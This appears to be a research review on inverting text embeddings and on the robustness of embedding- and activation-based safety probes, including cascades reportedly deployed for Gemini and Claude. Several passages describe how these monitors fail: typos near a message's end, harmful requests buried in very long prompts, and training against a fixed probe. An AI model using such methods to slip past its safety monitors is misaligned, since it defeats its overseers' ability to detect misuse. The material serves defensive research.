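The attack used at most five rounds of revision and considered only one candidate text per round, so a longer search might recover more. The health-related texts may have been easier to recover because many began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". They were also instructions to a chatbot, not medical records. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

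### What noise costs

The usual defence is to add Gaussian noise to each stored embedding. Morris and colleagues found that noise with σ = 0.01 reduced retrieval quality by only 2% but cut BLEU to 13% of its original value. More noise also severely damaged retrieval.

The effect on retrieval depends on how much the noise changes the similarity scores. For an embedding of 768 numbers, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.28, but it typically shifts the dot product with a question embedding of length 1 by only about 0.01, so the ranking changes mainly where two documents have almost equal scores. With σ = 0.1, scores typically shift by about 0.1, which is enough to reorder many documents.

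The noise does more damage to Vec2Text, which needs the whole difference between the target and the guess. If both vectors are noisy, their difference contains noise with a length of about 0.39, which obscures the useful part as the guess gets closer to the original.

An attacker can remove some of the noise before inverting an embedding. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this using only noisy embeddings. In their tests on GTR-base, Vec2Text had a BLEU score of 62.5 without noise. With σ = 0.01, the score was 19.2 even after they retrained Vec2Text on noisy embeddings, but denoising first raised it to 48.8. At σ = 0.02, their method still scored 39.7. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

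An attacker can't always rely on closeness between embeddings, because a text can have nearly the same embedding as the original but share little of its wording. Wang and colleagues also tested ZSInvert, a method that searches directly for text with a matching embedding. On another embedding model, GTE-base, its texts had an average cosine of 0.96 with the originals but scored 0.12 out of 1 for shared words. The new method's texts had a lower cosine, 0.86, but scored 0.63 for shared words. Methods trained on ordinary text partly avoid this mismatch because they tend to propose plausible sentences.

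Other defences face the same trade-off. *TextCrafter* (2025), which uses optimisation to calibrate the noise, treats privacy and usefulness as conflicting goals. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that retrieval remains effective only with minimal noise. It also describes a defence that multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. If the factor is a single positive number and the original embeddings had length 1, an attacker can undo the multiplication by rescaling the resulting embeddings to length 1.

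Seputis and colleagues rounded each coordinate to 8 bits, which allows at most 256 values. Across five collections, retrieval quality changed by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while BLEU scores for the recovered text fell from between 36 and 63 to between 16 and 27. However, the researchers used inversion models that other people had trained on unrounded embeddings. If the largest coordinate of a 768-number unit vector is 0.2, this kind of rounding typically moves the vector by only about 1% of its length, so an attacker who trained on rounded embeddings might recover much more. Without a test of such an attack, it is safer to protect embeddings as carefully as the original text, as Morris and colleagues recommend.

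## How reliable are safety classifiers that read embeddings?

A safety classifier compares one embedding or hidden state with a fixed boundary between harmful and harmless text, whereas a semantic cache compares two embeddings. Leading developers use such classifiers, which need little compute. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported that a tiny shift in the embeddings reduces their accuracy to chance. But the main shift tested was far larger than the paper stated, and classifiers tested on real model updates mostly kept their accuracy. Unfamiliar kinds of text are a bigger problem, and a few typos can hide a malicious message from a classifier even though the model still interprets it correctly.

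### A score and a threshold

The simplest design is a linear classifier, which gives each vector v the score

s(v) = w·v + b

and flags the text if the score is above a threshold, often zero. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. With a threshold of zero, the distance from v to the boundary is

|w·v + b| / |w|

This is the safe radius from a Lipschitz bound with L = |w|, so no shorter perturbation can change the decision. Most longer perturbations don't change it either, because only their component along w affects the score.

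A probe is a classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It adds little computation because the model has already computed those states. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) measured a delay of about 0.004 milliseconds for a linear probe and 158 milliseconds for a separate text classifier. Probes can also be trained with little labelled data. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) needed only 500 labelled prompts for each subject area.

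A common measure of accuracy is ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging text, so it can stay high even when that threshold becomes badly wrong.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. One cascade did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

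Anthropic uses a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that adding probes to a two-stage cascade cut its computing overhead eightfold. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Claude Fable 5's safeguards first screen the model's internal activations, and a second classifier then makes the final decision on flagged traffic. Anthropic says that when its classifiers detect cyber use, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over.

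Many newer probes are more complicated than a single linear score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the linear probe with a small recurrent network to improve accuracy. It notes that legitimate security work and attacks are often hard to tell apart, and that this is one of the problems keeping probes from wider use.

### A collapse under "2%" drift

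Developers regularly update their models, and a classifier trained on one version's embeddings may misclassify the next version's. Sahoo and colleagues simulated such updates by altering embeddings directly. They embedded 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen models and rescaled each embedding to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on 7,000 of the comments, then added Gaussian noise to the test comments' embeddings, shifted them all in the same direction, or rotated them all.

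The AUC fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50% and stayed there as the drift increased. All three kinds of drift had similar effects. The abstract gives the critical drift size as σ = 0.02 and equates it with a turn of about 1°, but σ means something different for each kind of drift. The table shows what σ = 0.02 amounts to in 896 dimensions, the width listed for the smaller model.

| Kind of drift | Length of the change | Turn |
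|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 31° |
| Same shift for every text | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° |

The noise is so much longer because σ applies to each coordinate separately. The noise results therefore cannot support the claim that a 1° turn ruins the classifier.

It is also unclear why noise of this size would reduce the classifier to guessing. In the paper's calculation, a typical score is 1 and the noise typically changes it by 0.60. The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and says that classification falls to chance below about 3. But this noise would reverse a score of 1 only about 5% of the time. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUC would fall from 85% to about 80%.

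The real loss could be larger, because the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the training comments. If random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, that standard deviation would be about 0.011, or half the size of the noise. Gaussian noise might then hide most of the differences between comments.

Sahoo and colleagues also report that the AUC collapses under a fixed shift, which is harder to explain. Shifting every embedding by σu, where u is a fixed direction, adds the same amount, σ(w·u), to every score. This can push many texts across the threshold, but it leaves their order unchanged. Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 affects some more than others, but typically by less than 0.1%, so the AUC should barely move.

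Something other than drift may have contributed to this result. For example, if the embeddings had been matched with the wrong labels because their order had changed, the AUC would be near 50% for every kind and size of drift. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but someone could check for it by rerunning the published code.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe texts about 20% harder to separate. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. They report that the larger model's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, while Alpman and Altun list 2,560 for Qwen3-4B, so it is unclear which model they used.

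Sahoo and colleagues' warning about confidence holds whatever caused the collapse. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 80%. A linear classifier calculates confidence from the distance to the boundary, so it can assign high confidence to a vector unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore need labelled examples to check whether a classifier still works after an update. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining it after every update, although they acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their simulated drift.

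### Tests on real model updates

A direct test would embed the same labelled texts with the old and new models and apply the old classifier, unchanged, to both sets of embeddings. It would measure separately how well the classifier ranks the texts and how well its threshold works, and compare the old classifier with one retrained on the new model's embeddings.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did this for four base models. Each had one successor that its developer had instruction-tuned and another that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tested them only on types of prompt left out of the training. The angles in the table show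 how far each update rotated the direction that points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Change after distillation | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (34.9°) | −0.006 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35.1°) | +0.017 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31.2°) | +0.027 (17.4°) |
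| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (30.5°) | +0.006 (17.1°) |

The old probes ranked prompts about as well as before, although the hidden states had moved a long way. In a preliminary run, the distilled models' hidden states had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals, which correspond to turns of 16° to 38°. Sahoo and colleagues' noise produced a turn of 31°, which is within that range. The results probably differ because noise moves each text independently, while an update moves similar texts in similar ways. Some of the movement may also have been at right angles to w, which doesn't affect the score.

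Instruction tuning made the XSTest prompts easier to separate. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned models had a higher AUC than probes trained on the base models in all four model families, by 0.016 to 0.052.

The threshold transferred less well than the weights. Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. A developer could therefore keep the old weights after such an update but would need to choose a new threshold. Alpman and Altun found that choosing one requires harmless prompts of the kind the system receives, because a threshold set on other text can produce far more false alarms.

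All these successors were trained from the probe's original model. To move a probe between unrelated models, Alpman and Altun ran 600 ordinary sentences through both and calculated the rotation that best matched the two sets of hidden states. The moved probes kept 94–99.5% of their advantage over guessing on tasks that depend only on the prompt. They did worse at predicting the new model's behavior, such as whether it would change its answer to agree with the user. On that task, probes trained on the new model had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for moved probes.

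A probe's reliability also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about authorship and found that probes changed little with post-training at the tokens of the text itself, but transferred only partly at the last position, where the answer forms. Tsatsos's results may therefore not apply to a probe that reads the last position of a formatted chat, because they came from prompts without the chat format.

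Transfer can also fail when developers use the probe as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe moved the model's hidden states across the probe's boundary, so that probe no longer detected harmful answers, although a newly fitted probe still could.

### Typos that the model ignores

A classifier can also fail without a model update. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on about 168,000 malicious and harmless messages, using Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of each message. At a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. After they made about three small changes to each message, such as a typo or a different punctuation mark, the probe caught only 85.4% at the same false alarm rate, missing more than five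 times as many malicious messages.

The models themselves were much less affected. Llama and two other models responded to original and altered prompts. A language model compared the responses and judged that the models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases. That figure includes a harsher test with a typo in every second word. Llama still answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of "Crance", even though the hidden state at the last token turned by 44°.

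A typo has its largest effect at its own token, where it rotates the hidden state by 43° to 56° on average. Within about ten tokens, the effect falls below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. The next table compares several fixes.

| Probe | Fall in catch rate after about three slips |
|---|---|
| Reads the last token | 12.0 points |
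| Same, but trained on messages with slips | 3.7 points |
| Reads the end of a fixed text of about 30 tokens added after the message | 0.6 points |
| Reads the whole message, with learned weights for each token | 0.5 points |

Reading more tokens helps less when the typos are spread through the message. With a typo in every second word, the probe with learned weights lost 3.8 points, while one that weighted all tokens equally lost 16.8.

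A classifier's output can also stay the same when the model's response changes. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues compared harmful requests that a model refused with altered versions, including rephrasings, meant to make it comply. Small probes in the middle layers often still detected the harmful intent when the model complied. Since either the model or its classifier can be more stable than the other, a developer has to test both. Deliberate evasion is harder to address, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the classifier.

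### Unfamiliar topics, languages and lengths

Text from new sources hurt the probes' performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. On the left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe caught only 39% of the malicious ones at a 1% false alarm rate, even without typos.

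Tsatsos found a similar problem with thresholds. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes also lost much of their advantage over a classifier that uses only the prompt's characters. Their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but only 0.03 higher for Llama-3.1-8B on OR-Bench. The probes may therefore rely partly on wording that sounds harmful.

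Some topics remain difficult to classify even with a classifier trained specifically for them. Ermellino and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subject area and measured F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The scores were often above 0.90 for finance and law but only in the low to mid 0.70s for implicit hate speech, which rarely contains obvious warning words.

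Translation caused a much smaller loss in Alpman and Altun's test, where probes for prompt injection had an AUC of 0.999 on the original prompts and 0.98 on Turkish translations. That test covered only one language and one kind of attack. Ermellino and colleagues covered 16 languages, but they trained a new classifier for each, so their results don't show whether a classifier works in a language it was not trained on.

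A probe can miss nearly all harmful requests when the prompts are long. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, raising the score of each of those 100 tokens by 10 raises the average by only about 0.001.

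Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts.
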